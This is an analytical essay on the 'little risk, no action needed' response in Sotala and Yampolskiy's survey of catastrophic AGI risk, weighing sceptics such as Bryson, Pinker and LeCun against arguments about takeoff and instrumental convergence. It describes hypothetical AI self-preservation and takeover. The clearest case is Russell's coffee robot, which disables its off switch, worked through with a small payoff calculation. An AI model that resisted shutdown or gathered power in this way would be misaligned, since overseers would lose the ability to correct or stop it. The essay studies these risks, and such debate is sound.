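# The "Little Risk, No Action Needed" Response to Artificial General Intelligence

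## What the survey means by "little risk, no action needed"

In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, which sorts the field's opinions, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) use the label "little risk, no action needed" for sceptics who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive but see no special danger in it. AGI is artificial intelligence that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains, including ones new to it. Some other researchers think such systems could do enormous damage to the world.

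The label combines the claim that AGI poses no special danger with the claim that nobody needs to take special measures against it. A person can hold either claim without the other, and some of the writers grouped under the label do.

### The survey and its versions

*Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* was meant to map a scattered literature by covering every major kind of proposal for dealing with AGI risk, with brief comments on each. It was written by Kaj Sotala, Roman Yampolskiy and Luke Muehlhauser. Sotala was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that works on the dangers of advanced AI, and Muehlhauser then ran it. Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. In November 2012 they released a draft and invited a week of public comments. They wrote that they had met nobody who knew all of these proposals, and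 that they had not known them all themselves. They also said that their comments came from "an SI-ish point of view", SI being the Singularity Institute, MIRI's earlier name. So they thought the people they placed in the "little risk, no action needed" category were mistaken.

They hoped to place the text in a sequel to *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 essay collection. MIRI instead issued it in July 2013 as a technical report, *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, with Sotala and Yampolskiy as its only authors. In his announcement, Sotala counted 82 pages and more than 250 references, and said he had done the vast majority of the work. The physics journal *Physica Scripta* put a version online on 19 December 2014 and printed it in January 2015, with thanks to Muehlhauser for extensive help. Callaghan, Miller and colleagues included a later version as two chapters of *The Technological Singularity*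 (2017) and kept the little-risk heading. The journal text describes the debate as it stood around 2013 and doesn't cover the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which came out in 2014, too late to be included.

### The danger that the sceptics deny

The survey defines a catastrophic risk as one that might seriously damage human well-being worldwide and kill at least ten million people. An existential risk threatens human extinction. Sotala and Yampolskiy acknowledge that owners of AGI could misuse it, such as to seize power, but they focus on systems that cause harm their owners never intended.

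The survey describes two routes to catastrophe. One is gradual and requires no dramatic event. Firms automate work because machines do it more cheaply, faster or with fewer errors, and AGI would extend this to most jobs. People hand over one decision after another, each time for a sensible reason, until society depends on the machines and can't easily replace them, even if they no longer obey people.

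The other route is a sudden jump in the number or ability of AGIs. Hardware might improve faster than software, so that when someone works out how to build an AGI, there are already enough computers to run thousands or millions of copies. AGIs might design faster chips, which would let them think faster and design the next generation of chips sooner. Or an AGI might design a more intelligent successor, which then designs an even more intelligent one.

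A jump of this kind could follow a long quiet period. Suppose that human work is the bottleneck in improving AGI. Automating half of that work at most doubles the pace, which looks harmless. Cutting the human share from a half to one per cent then speeds things up by a further factor of up to fifty. (Sotala and Yampolskiy put it at ninety-nine, but Amdahl's law, the rule they compare it to, gives fifty.)

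The speed at which AGIs gain power matters because it determines how much time people have to correct mistakes. In a soft takeoff, AGIs become far more powerful than humans, but slowly enough for people to keep intervening. In a hard takeoff, an AGI gains effective control of the world within a few years or less. The survey takes these terms from the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Stephan Bugaj, who used "hard" only for takeoffs lasting months or less. It extends the period to a few years on the grounds that society probably couldn't react properly even in that time. The survey also considers a soft takeoff risky, because it could leave many AGIs in competition, with the advantage going to those least constrained by respect for human values.

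Power alone does no harm, so the argument that AGI is dangerous must also include a reason why a powerful AGI would act against human interests. The argument relies on three ideas for this.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives self-preservation as an example. An agent is more likely to achieve a future goal if it is still around to pursue it, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it doesn't value its own survival. It also has a reason to acquire resources, because they help with nearly any goal. On this account, an AGI could come into conflict with people without being hostile to them.

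The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. A superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field, could conceivably have the sole aim of counting the grains of sand on Boracay. If that is right, nobody can rely on a very intelligent machine to become kind. But the thesis only concerns what is possible, and Bostrom notes that it leaves open how easy it would be to give a machine any particular goal. He adds that simple goals like counting sand would be easier to build in than human-like values, but that is a separate engineering claim that needs its own evidence.

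Fragility of value is the thesis that a system with most human values could still produce a terrible outcome because it lacks one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI researcher, argued for it in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He gives the example of a mind that has nearly all human values but doesn't get bored. It would replay a single, highly optimised experience until the end of time. The worry depends on the flawed system controlling the future. An AGI that people can still correct might have the same gap but do far less harm.

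Together, these ideas explain how a catastrophe could happen without anyone intending harm. They do not establish how likely one is, which leaves sceptics considerable room to argue that the risk is small.

### Where the category sits

Sotala and Yampolskiy divide responses to AGI risk into societal proposals, external constraints on what an AGI can do (such as confining it), and internal constraints (designing it to have safe motives). The societal proposals include doing nothing, integrating AGIs into law and the economy, regulating research, enhancing human abilities, and giving up the technology.

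"Do nothing" has three variants. Some writers think AGI is too distant to be worth attention. Others say "let them kill us". Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, for example, suggested that more intelligent machines would be a better thing to have in the universe than humanity. The survey places "little risk, no action needed" between these two positions.

The people under this heading make several different arguments. One is that AGI's ethical and social dangers will be no worse than those of other technologies. Another is that machines will have no motive to act against people. A third is that superintelligence is impossible, which still leaves room for human-level AGI and whatever harm a great many human-level machines could do. A fourth is that development will take a long time and leave ample opportunity to deal with problems later. This argument is about timing and is close to the "too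 distant" variant, since someone who makes it may think the eventual danger is large. Finally, the category is defined to include people who find the possible harm acceptable, though the survey's discussion under this heading names no one who holds that view.

Some of the authors fit the heading only in part, because their views don't amount to "no action needed". Anne Jenkins thinks a machine will turn on humans only if somebody programs it to value itself above them, but still regards AGI as a real concern. Francis Heylighen expects intelligence to grow through a worldwide network of people and machines, but allows that the change will bring its own challenges.

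The survey's verdict covers all three variants at once. To ignore AGI risk completely, Sotala and Yampolskiy write, a person would seem to need a confident belief in at least one of four propositions:

1. AGI is very remote.
2. AGI carries no major risk even if somebody builds it.
3. Hardly any useful work is possible yet.
4. It would not matter if AGIs destroyed humanity.

The survey rejects all of these propositions. It argues that experts disagree too widely about dates to justify certainty that AGI is either near or far off. Useful research can already start, and if some broad class of designs turns out to be unsafe, it is better to learn this before people have invested heavily in it. The survey's reply to the fourth proposition is that much about present-day humans is worth preserving.

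The little-risk response depends on the second proposition, that there is no major risk. The survey gives a two-part reason for doubting it. AGIs seem very likely to gain great power, possibly very fast, and human values are so complex and fragile that it could be very difficult to build AGIs that would not do immense damage with that power. "Could be" is appropriately cautious, because the argument counts against confidently denying the risk but falls well short of showing that the risk is high.

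The list is also less complete than it looks, because several moderate doubts can combine into a strong one. Someone might give even odds that AGI is not remote, that it would be dangerous if built, and that early work can help. If the three questions are independent, this person should see a one-in-eight chance that there is useful work to do now on a real danger, without being confident of any of the four propositions. The verdict still holds, because the possible loss is so large that a one-in-eight chance is far too high to ignore.

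### From a small risk to no action

Earlier in the same discussion the authors name another circumstance in which doing nothing could be reasonable: the available measures might seem too expensive. Cost does not appear among the four propositions, yet it is what connects the risk claim to the action claim. A simple inequality shows how. Acting pays when

*p* × *L* × *r* > *C*

where *p* is the probability of the catastrophe if nobody acts, *L* is the loss it would cause, *r* is the share of the risk that the measure removes, and *C* is the cost of the measure, including any benefits given up. The risk claim says that *p* is small, or that *L* is. The action claim says that the whole left side is smaller than *C*. A small *p* does not get anyone there on its own if *L* is very large and *C* modest.

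The survey uses asteroids as an illustration. In many models, civilisation-threatening impacts occur once every 500,000 years or less often, though some cannot rule out one every 100,000 years. Even the higher rate means a chance of just under 0.1 per cent per century, yet people generally consider preventing impacts worth studying.

To see why, suppose for illustration that an impact would kill a billion people and that a programme of detection and deflection would halve the risk. At 0.1 per cent per century, the programme would save an average of 500,000 lives a century, or 5,000 a year. The economist Charles Jones reports in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. Even at a tenth of that figure, the programme would be worth $5 billion a year, or $1 billion at the lower impact rate.

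Sotala and Yampolskiy add that AGI within a century seems considerably more probable than an asteroid impact, that a hard takeoff would then have a reasonable chance of happening, and that the topic is therefore "at the very least worth studying". The comparison supports this modest conclusion, but not much more. An impact is itself the catastrophe, while the arrival of AGI is only a precondition for one, so the comparison still needs the probability of catastrophe given AGI, which the sceptics say is tiny. If AGI has an even chance of arriving this century, that probability would have to be below 0.2 per cent for the total to fall under the asteroid figure. An estimate that low requires a lot of confidence about an untried technology, but the asteroid comparison cannot show that the estimate is wrong.

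The two probabilities also rest on different kinds of evidence. Asteroid impact rates come from a long physical record. Shulman and Thornley point out in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that no event has yet killed five billion people, their threshold for a global catastrophe, so there are no long-run frequencies to use. They call their estimates for AI more speculative than those for nuclear war and engineered pandemics. They add that precision is often unnecessary, since it can be enough to know that a risk exceeds some low value. The other uncertain quantity is *r*. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path years ahead and engineers can plan to change it, but Sotala and Yampolskiy admit that they don't know which sciences safe AGI will require or how much progress those sciences will need to make.

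In Jones's model, the best level of safety spending depends heavily on *r*. A person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction from AI. The best ratio of safety spending to consumption is the product of three quantities: the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by one per cent, the size of the risk, and the value of the person's remaining life in years of consumption. Cautious values of 0.01, 1 per cent and 180 give a ratio of 1.8 per cent. In the full model, with a 1 per cent risk over ten years, half of which can be removed, the best level of spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP. Halving the risk lowers it to 8.3 per cent. These figures do not count future generations.

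In some versions of Jones's model, the right amount to spend is nothing. He describes these as essentially cases where the risk is low and money also does little to reduce it. Even for the 1 per cent risk, his approximate formula gives zero spending if a whole year's GDP would remove less than about a sixth of the removable part. He assumes it would remove half, but nobody has measured this. So "no action needed" can be true even where "little risk" is false, if nothing people could buy would help.

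*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that a planner acting for society would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid doom, even at a sceptic's estimate of the risk. The model uses a probability of about 1 per cent to represent the view of Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher whose estimate is among the lowest given by experts. The calculation assumes that the sacrifice would remove the risk entirely, but real measures would achieve less.

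Opponents of regulation tend to focus on its downsides. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis, who sees "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risks at present, because regulation would hold back progress that "delivers extraordinary benefits". If he is right, *C* is very large, but that doesn't show that *p* is small. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a 2000 paper prompted by fears about a particle collider, makes the general point that benefits may justify running a risk, but weighing costs and benefits cannot show that the risk is negligible. *C* also differs from one measure to the next. McGinnis opposes regulation at present, but the survey also lists him among those who want governments to fund research into safe AGI.

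## The arguments of 1996 to 2012 and the survey's replies

McGinnis's case against regulation concerns the drawbacks of acting, while the nine works that Sotala and Yampolskiy cite under "little risk, no action needed" mostly address the risk itself. The writers of 1996 to 2003 asked why an intelligent machine would want power over people and how it could get that power. Those of 2008 to 2012 asked how fast and how far machine intelligence could grow.

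### Would machines want power?

At a workshop at Tufts University in March 1995, scientists and journalists discussed a future in which intelligent machines made all the critical decisions and inevitably concluded that humanity was not worth supporting. When the roboticist Rodney Brooks suggested that this might not happen, someone called him "conservative". Joanna Bryson and Phil Kime begin *Just Another Artifact* (1998) with this episode and ask why even computer scientists have such fears.

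Bryson and Kime, then at the University of Edinburgh, regard AI as an artifact like a factory, a weapon or a political system. People design and control it, and the danger is that they will misuse it through carelessness or malevolence. Bryson and Kime think the fear of ambitious machines comes from over-identifying with them. People treat language, mathematics and reason as the essence of being human, partly to set themselves apart from animals. When a machine does one of these things, they assume it has the rest of a human mind too, including the desire for power. But a chess computer that beats most people has no representation of power or society in its program, and nobody thinks a calculator wants anything. Evolution produced the human mixture of abilities and drives, and a machine that has one of them doesn't automatically have the others.

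The psychological part of this argument explains why people might fear AI without good reason. It can't show that the fear is wrong, since someone who over-identifies with machines could still be right about the danger. The argument therefore depends on the claim that intelligence doesn't bring desire.

Blay Whitby and Kane Oliver (2000), in *How to Avoid a Robot Takeover*, make the same claim against Kevin Warwick, a British cyberneticist who predicted that vastly more intelligent machines would dominate people. They suspect that such predictions project human motives onto machines. Gaining power over people would take robots a great deal of effort, above all in learning enough about the world, and Whitby and Oliver wonder why robots would bother. They grant that a malevolent person could program the motive in, but they consider human malevolence a separate and familiar problem. Jenkins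 partly agreed in 2003, since she too thought somebody would have to program the motive in.

Sotala and Yampolskiy find the idea that AGIs would lack a motive intuitively appealing, but they argue that almost any goal would give an AGI one through instrumental convergence. They add that designers may not foresee how the parts of a complex system will interact, so an AGI could end up with goals that nobody intended.

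This is a good answer to Jenkins, since it gives a machine a reason to preserve itself that nobody has to program in. It only partly answers Whitby and Oliver. Instrumental convergence gives a machine a reason to seek power, but the effort also has to be worthwhile. A system whose only goal is to book a flight by this evening gains little from taking over an airline, while one with an open-ended goal, such as making as much money as possible, gains much more.

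The argument doesn't apply to the chess program, because it can't represent being switched off. An AGI could, since by definition it can handle a wide variety of domains, but it could understand power without having goals that power would serve. The dispute is therefore about what kind of goals developers give AGIs, and Sotala and Yampolskiy themselves acknowledge that the right design might partly avoid the problem.

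One of Bryson and Kime's own examples supports the survey's argument, which is about harm that nobody intended. In the 1980s, a programmer wrote an internet worm to run on as many computers as possible. Because of a programming mistake, it copied itself repeatedly on each machine until the machine was practically disabled. Bryson and Kime correctly point out that the worm no more intended this than a bomb intends to destroy a city. But the example also shows that a machine can cause unintended harm without having desires. Since Bryson and Kime count carelessness as misuse, they might even classify an AGI with a badly chosen goal as an example of the danger they warn about.

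### Does intelligence bring power?

In his 1996 book *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence*, Whitby argues that, historically, being cleverer than others has not reliably put people in charge, and he expects computers to extend what people can do instead of taking their place. He and Oliver use the historical point against Warwick, who treats intelligence as sufficient for power. They call this view "clearly false" and suggest that hubris makes academics prone to believe it.

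Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that AGIs would have other advantages, though they offer no historical counterexample. An AGI could have itself copied, and a large population of copies might have considerable economic and political influence even if none of them was superintelligent. AGIs of similar design could plausibly coordinate better than people do. An AGI that merely thought twice as fast as a person would win at any intellectual task with a time limit, including those that need social skill.

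The remarks on copying and coordination do answer Whitby's point, because numbers and organisation bring power in human societies, and his history compares individuals, who cannot copy themselves. But every copy of an AGI needs a computer, which somebody owns and can switch off. Copies with the same design may also pursue different aims once their owners give them different jobs. So the argument shows how AGIs could become powerful without relying on intelligence alone, but not that they probably would.

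Whitby and Oliver had already conceded much of this. They discuss the social scientist Perri 6, who argued that a takeover would require real-world knowledge, judgement and collective action. He thought robots could acquire these only by becoming "machine persons" and taking full part in human society, so they would gain any power by means that people already consider legitimate. Whitby and Oliver call this a powerful argument but deny that it makes a takeover impossible. They cite experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. The results suggest that some kinds of moral behaviour are entirely rational, so programmers could build them in, and other research suggests that software agents could learn to cooperate. They also warn that devices able to exchange software could turn "a functional creep into a functional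 gallop". So on copying and coordination, they differ from the survey mainly about how likely a takeover is.

People could also give machines power. Whitby and Oliver call this "cultural reliance": people care more about comfort than about controlling technology, and more or less willingly surrender control. This closely resembles the survey's gradual route to catastrophe. The history of clever individuals is irrelevant to it, because the machines don't have to defeat anyone. Whitby and Oliver think humanity would have to make a fairly large number of clearly mistaken choices for this to happen, but Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a series of choices that each look sensible at the time. If they are right, people can't count on recognising the mistakes as they make them.

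### How fast could AGI develop?

*I, Rodney Brooks, am a robot* (Brooks, 2008) discusses the singularity, the idea that machine intelligence will suddenly far surpass the human level. Brooks, who directed MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in the late 1990s, argues that powerful AI won't come from a sudden "big bang" and is already evolving in symbiosis with people. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite him for the argument that there will be ample time. They add, in favour of waiting, that later safety work may be more effective because researchers will know more about what AGI is like.

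However, a technology that develops gradually can still change the world within a few years. Brooks's claim is also a much stronger argument against a hard takeoff than against the slow transfer of decisions to machines, which doesn't require a sudden change.

According to the survey, a slow start is a poor guide to what follows. A takeoff might be soft for ten years and then turn hard after a hardware breakthrough. Progress could also jump when machines take over most of the research. Sotala and Yampolskiy gave a speed-up of ninety-nine for this case, although Amdahl's law allows at most fifty.

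The computer engineer Gene Amdahl proposed the law in 1967 for computers that split work between processors. Suppose that people do a share *h* of the research and machines do the rest *s* times as fast as people would. Compared with research done entirely by people, the speed is

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

Even infinitely fast machines can't raise this above 1/*h*, because the human part still takes just as long. The limit is 2 when *h* is 50 per cent and 100 when *h* is 1 per cent, a fiftyfold increase. The figure of ninety-nine may come from comparing with all-human research, since a hundred times as fast is ninety-nine times faster.

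Real machines would not be infinitely fast. The table gives the speed of research as a multiple of the all-human speed.

| Human share of the work | Machines 10 times as fast as people | Machines 100 times as fast | Infinitely fast machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

With machines ten times as fast as people, cutting the human share, *h*, from 50 to 1 per cent speeds research up only fivefold. With machines a hundred times as fast, the same cut speeds it up about twenty-five-fold. Any delay that machines can't shorten, such as waiting for an experiment to finish, has the same effect as human work, so it counts towards *h*.

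These corrections weaken the survey's warning, but several years of modest gains still would not prove that progress will stay modest. However, a laboratory that had reached a human share of 10 per cent would already be working five to ten times as fast as before, and its staff would notice. The false sense of security would last until the final jump only if the human share fell from a half to almost nothing in one step, or too quickly for anyone to respond.

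### Is there a limit?

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers argued that human-level AI would lead to somewhat more intelligent AI, and then to systems as far beyond the smartest people as people are beyond mice. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 responses, including papers by the computer scientist Drew McDermott and the cyberneticist Heylighen. Both rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one.

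McDermott objected that each improvement might be smaller than the last, so that the total approaches a limit, and that no known method of improvement works without end. Repeated square roots illustrate the first point. Starting from 100, they give 10, 3.16, 1.78, 1.33, and so on towards 1. Each result feeds into the next, as in self-improvement, but the results level off instead of exploding.

The example proves that feedback doesn't guarantee explosive growth, but not that self-improvement must stall. If each step instead adds 10 per cent, the sequence runs 100, 110, 121, 133 and grows without limit. The arithmetic gives no evidence about which rule describes machines that design machines.

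In *The Singularity*, his reply to the 26 papers, Chalmers answers that his argument specified a minimum gain in intelligence at every step, which rules out ever-shrinking steps. That deals with the formal objection, but he then needs a reason to believe that every generation will achieve the minimum. He offers what he calls the proportionality thesis: if one designer is more intelligent than another by some amount, the systems it can design will be more intelligent by at least a similar amount. He admits that the question is difficult and that he has no knockdown argument. His reply to the second objection is better. He needs an extendible method only to get from human-level AI to something a little above it, and he expects more intelligent systems to find new methods.

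McDermott had also argued from the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which implies that no efficient procedure can solve every case of certain hard problems. Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon replied that an intelligence explosion only requires machines to vastly outperform people, not to solve all such problems efficiently. According to Muehlhauser, McDermott accepted the reply.

If there is a limit to intelligence, its height matters a great deal. Chalmers thinks it would be extremely surprising if evolution had come close to exhausting what is possible. Even if it had, he says, speed and numbers could make up much of the difference. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. McDermott, on Chalmers's account, accepts that AI could rise somewhat above the human level, so he is hard to cite in support of the view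 that superintelligence is impossible. Many such systems working together at high speed could have very great combined ability.

Sotala and Yampolskiy make a similar point against everyone who argues from limits: an AGI doesn't have to be much more intelligent than people to be dangerous. The point is especially strong against the physicist David Deutsch, who argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that human minds are already universal reasoners, so computers can at best speed up the experiments needed to test and refine theories. If he is right, no machine will have ideas that people could not in principle reach. But his argument does not rule out a machine reaching those ideas sooner, and reaching them first can decide the outcome in a conflict or a market.

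Deutsch also suggested that people's ability to cope with change will grow as technology speeds up. The survey doesn't answer this directly. Technology often supplies remedies for the problems it causes, but with AGI the remedies might depend on the systems that people were trying to control.

The AI researcher Monica Anderson argued in 2010 that the world's unpredictability limits how intelligent anything can effectively be. That would restrain the most ambitious plans, since an AGI couldn't work out the next fifty years in advance. But some minds would still predict better than others, and even a small advantage can matter. A trader who predicts prices slightly better than everyone else can get rich without predicting them well.

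Heylighen's main argument is that intelligence depends on a body and a society. In *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012) he argued that a stand-alone computer is extremely unlikely to become superintelligent, because many minds working together always outmatch an individual one. He expected superintelligence to come from a worldwide network, which he called a "global brain". Chalmers replies that if bodies and culture are necessary, developers can give AI a robotic body and put it among other intelligent systems.

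Sotala and Yampolskiy add that an AGI could be spread across the world as copies that communicate well enough to behave more like parts of one mind than like separate individuals. If such systems made up most of the global brain, they might do things that the human part didn't agree with. Heylighen's argument is still a good one against the idea of a lone machine thinking its way to supremacy in a sealed laboratory, but it offers little reassurance about a large population of connected AGIs, which would have the social advantages he considers decisive.

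### What the authors wanted done

Few of these arguments imply that no action is needed. Whitby and Oliver think a takeover is possible but improbable, but deny that "we can afford to be complacent". They want failsafe mechanisms, ethical programming, "buddy systems" and humans as the final arbiters of decisions. Since none of these will be infallible, they also want people to scrutinize any government order that would make a technology compulsory for everyone. They expect people to adopt such measures, and think a takeover would be more likely if people overlooked them. Their low estimate therefore assumes that people will act, so it can't support the claim that action is unnecessary.

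Bryson and Kime call for humans to regularly audit AI systems whose behaviour isn't fully predictable, possibly with monitoring programs built on substantially different architectures. They point out that such precautions were already standard for critical software, including that used in manned space flight. The survey reports that they consider AI's dangers no worse than those of other technologies. This is accurate but can make their view sound more relaxed than it is, because their comparison includes weapons and defence systems, which everyone agrees need special care. In *Just an Artifact* (2011), their rewrite of the paper, they still hold that AI's threats are "not qualitatively different" from those of other artifacts, and complain that people largely ignore the threats from other artifacts.

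McDermott comes closer to the label, though for a different reason. He thought the singularity shouldn't get much attention because environmental catastrophe and nuclear war mattered more. Chalmers replies that even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within a century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it, which would still leave millions free to work on the environment.

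Bryson later objected that a writer who cited the 1998 paper had made "a gross oversimplification" of its point. She wrote that autonomous weapons already kill people, though not because an AI has turned evil. She has continued to maintain that robots will not take over the world, and she considers the debate about the singularity a distraction. But she has called some of the fears realistic, including Bostrom's account of an overwhelming, self-modifying superintelligence. She objects to placing the problem decades in the future, because human culture is already transforming the planet in ways that nobody intended.

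She is most concerned about people who avoid blame by pretending that robots are responsible for their own actions, and about organisations that use predictions of individual behaviour to addict customers or discourage certain groups from voting. She wants legal controls on the use of personal data. In 2010 she helped write Britain's Principles of Robotics, under which robots are products that should be safe and secure, and people should always be able to find out who is responsible for a robot.

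## The position from 2014 to 2022

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the dispute to a much larger audience. BioEdge reported that it became a New York Times bestseller, with endorsements from Elon Musk and Bill Gates. In January 2015 nearly 200 public intellectuals wrote essays on machines that think for the website Edge.org. MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* quotes the prompt, which mentioned Bostrom's superintelligence and a warning from Stephen Hawking. The well-known scientists who now called the risk small repeated many of the older arguments about motives and time. They also relied much more on the claim that competent engineers would routinely build in safeguards.

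### Brooks and Pinker

In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), Rodney Brooks told worried readers to relax. He argued that deep learning, the technique behind the recent advances, could teach a machine to recognise a cat in a picture but gave it no intentions. As an example, he described the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner from his former company, which steers around furniture and circles over dirty patches but doesn't know that people or houses exist. He wrote that, with spectacular luck, thirty years of work would produce AI with the intentionality of a lizard. A malevolent AI would need intentions, a deep understanding of people and the physical means to outdo them, and Brooks thought developing these would most likely take centuries.

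Brooks also cited a study of 95 predictions about when human-level AI will arrive, in which experts did no better than anyone else. He concluded that nobody knows. That is a good reason to distrust both forecasts that AGI is near and his own estimate of centuries. General-purpose AI has since advanced much faster than he expected, so his case now depends on what he said about intentions.

He was arguing against the idea of malevolent AI, which Bostrom's argument doesn't require. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, a reply published by the World Economic Forum in 2014, called for research to start early because it would take several decades, not because human-level AI was likely within twenty years.

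Brooks later argued that a program clever enough to subvert society in pursuit of its goals would have to understand the problems it was causing. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, became the sceptics' main opponent in these years. He replied in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019) that the program might understand the damage it was causing but not treat it as a problem, if its goal left out the thing people valued.

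In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, an essay for Edge, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) argues that being smart is not the same as wanting something. He attributes the human desire to dominate to natural selection and accuses pessimists of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto machines. Whitby and Oliver had made much the same argument about motives in 2000. Pinker adds that engineers would need only the common sense that goes into designing table saws and cars, and that slow progress would give them plenty of time to learn from mistakes.

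In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), Pinker also addressed scenarios in which an AI pursues a badly chosen goal, such as making paper clips out of all the matter it can reach. He called them self-refuting because they require designers who are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it, and a machine that can rearrange atoms but can't work out what people meant. He argued that balancing conflicting goals and interpreting a request in context are part of intelligence.

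This is a good objection to stories in which the machine misunderstands an instruction, but it doesn't address a machine that understands the instruction and isn't motivated to follow it. Pinker's own distinction between being smart and wanting something counts against him here, because it implies that a machine could know what people want without wanting it too.

In the Future of Life Institute's podcast debate *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), Pinker answered the argument from self-preservation by pointing out that his iPhone does nothing to stop him dropping it into a toilet, and that a bee dies when it stings to defend its colony. These examples refute the claim that every complex system must protect itself. But the phone can't foresee its destruction, and instrumental convergence predicts self-preservation only where survival helps achieve the goal. The bee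 is no exception, because it defends its colony better by stinging than by staying alive.

Pinker and Russell also drew opposite lessons from nuclear power. Pinker blames exaggerated fear for the loss of a clean source of energy and worries that the same could happen to AI. Russell says the industry lost those benefits because it paid too little attention to the risks, which led to Chernobyl. Both effects can be real, and Pinker's is a legitimate drawback of sounding the alarm. But Pinker also trusts in a culture of safety, and Russell points out that such a culture consists of people looking for ways a technology could fail and preventing those failures. Pinker's low estimate of the risk therefore assumes that people will take a good deal of action, as Whitby and Oliver's did.

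### What Etzioni's poll measured

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, tried to settle the matter by surveying experts. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous questionnaire in March 2016 to 193 of its fellows, who are honoured as long-standing contributors to the field, and 80 replied. The only question was when "we will achieve" superintelligence, and it quoted Bostrom's definition of the term.

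| Answer | Share of replies | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. By that definition, 92 per cent of the fellows placed superintelligence beyond the horizon, and he presented this as evidence that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity.

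The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell objected in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (MIT Technology Review, 2016) that the poll had no question about a threat. Someone who expected superintelligence in forty years and thought it would probably kill everyone would have given the same answer as someone who expected it then and looked forward to it. Russell had answered "more than 25 years". Three-quarters of respondents expected superintelligence to arrive eventually.

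Dafoe and Russell added that Bostrom had surveyed the hundred most cited AI researchers about consequences, and that more than half of the respondents gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level machine intelligence would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. In his published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an insult to Bostrom and defended the value of data, but he didn't address the objection that his data were about timing.

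AI Impacts later asked researchers directly how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Half put the probability at 5 per cent or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president, complained that such questions promote the idea of an existential threat. Even if he is right about the wording, Etzioni's poll is no substitute, because it provides no evidence about safety.

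### The robot that fetches coffee

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, September 2019), Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that intelligence does not by itself create a drive to dominate. They wrote that AI, which did not evolve, lacks the survival instinct that evolution gave animals. They added that intelligence and dominance are not closely linked even among animals. Female Asian elephants, for example, are highly intelligent but live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. LeCun and Zador did worry about AI weapons, lost jobs and rising inequality, and they thought talk of a robot takeover distracted people from these problems.

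The elephants show that intelligence can exist without a drive to dominate, but evolution may not be the only source of such drives. Russell made this point when LeCun posted the article on Facebook, in an exchange that *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. He described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch it off, but the robot can first press a button that disables that person. If it simply maximises its reward, it will press the button, even though nobody gave it emotions or a survival instinct.

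A simplified version, in which the robot can disable its own off switch, shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, and *p* is the chance that someone switches it off first. Its designers can attach a penalty, *c*, to disabling the switch. Leaving the switch alone has an expected value of 1 − *p*, while disabling it guarantees delivery and yields 1 − *c*, so the robot disables the switch whenever *c* is less than *p*.

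Suppose *p* is 0.02 and there is no penalty. Leaving the switch alone is worth 0.98 and disabling it is worth 1, so the robot disables it. With a penalty of 0.05, disabling the switch is worth 0.95, so the robot leaves it alone.

LeCun in effect answered Russell that designers will add *c*. He thought a person would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and compared Russell's scenario to building cars without brakes. He pointed out that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. He also expected that designers could correct an objective that turned out badly and could build specialised machines capable of defeating a rogue one.

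Russell replied that people give machines the wrong objectives all the time. Facebook had once chosen content to maximise clicks, and by LeCun's account it stopped because of the side effects. LeCun found this unremarkable, since the company had noticed the problem and fixed it. The episode supports Russell's point that a capable company can choose a bad objective, and LeCun's point that it can then change it.

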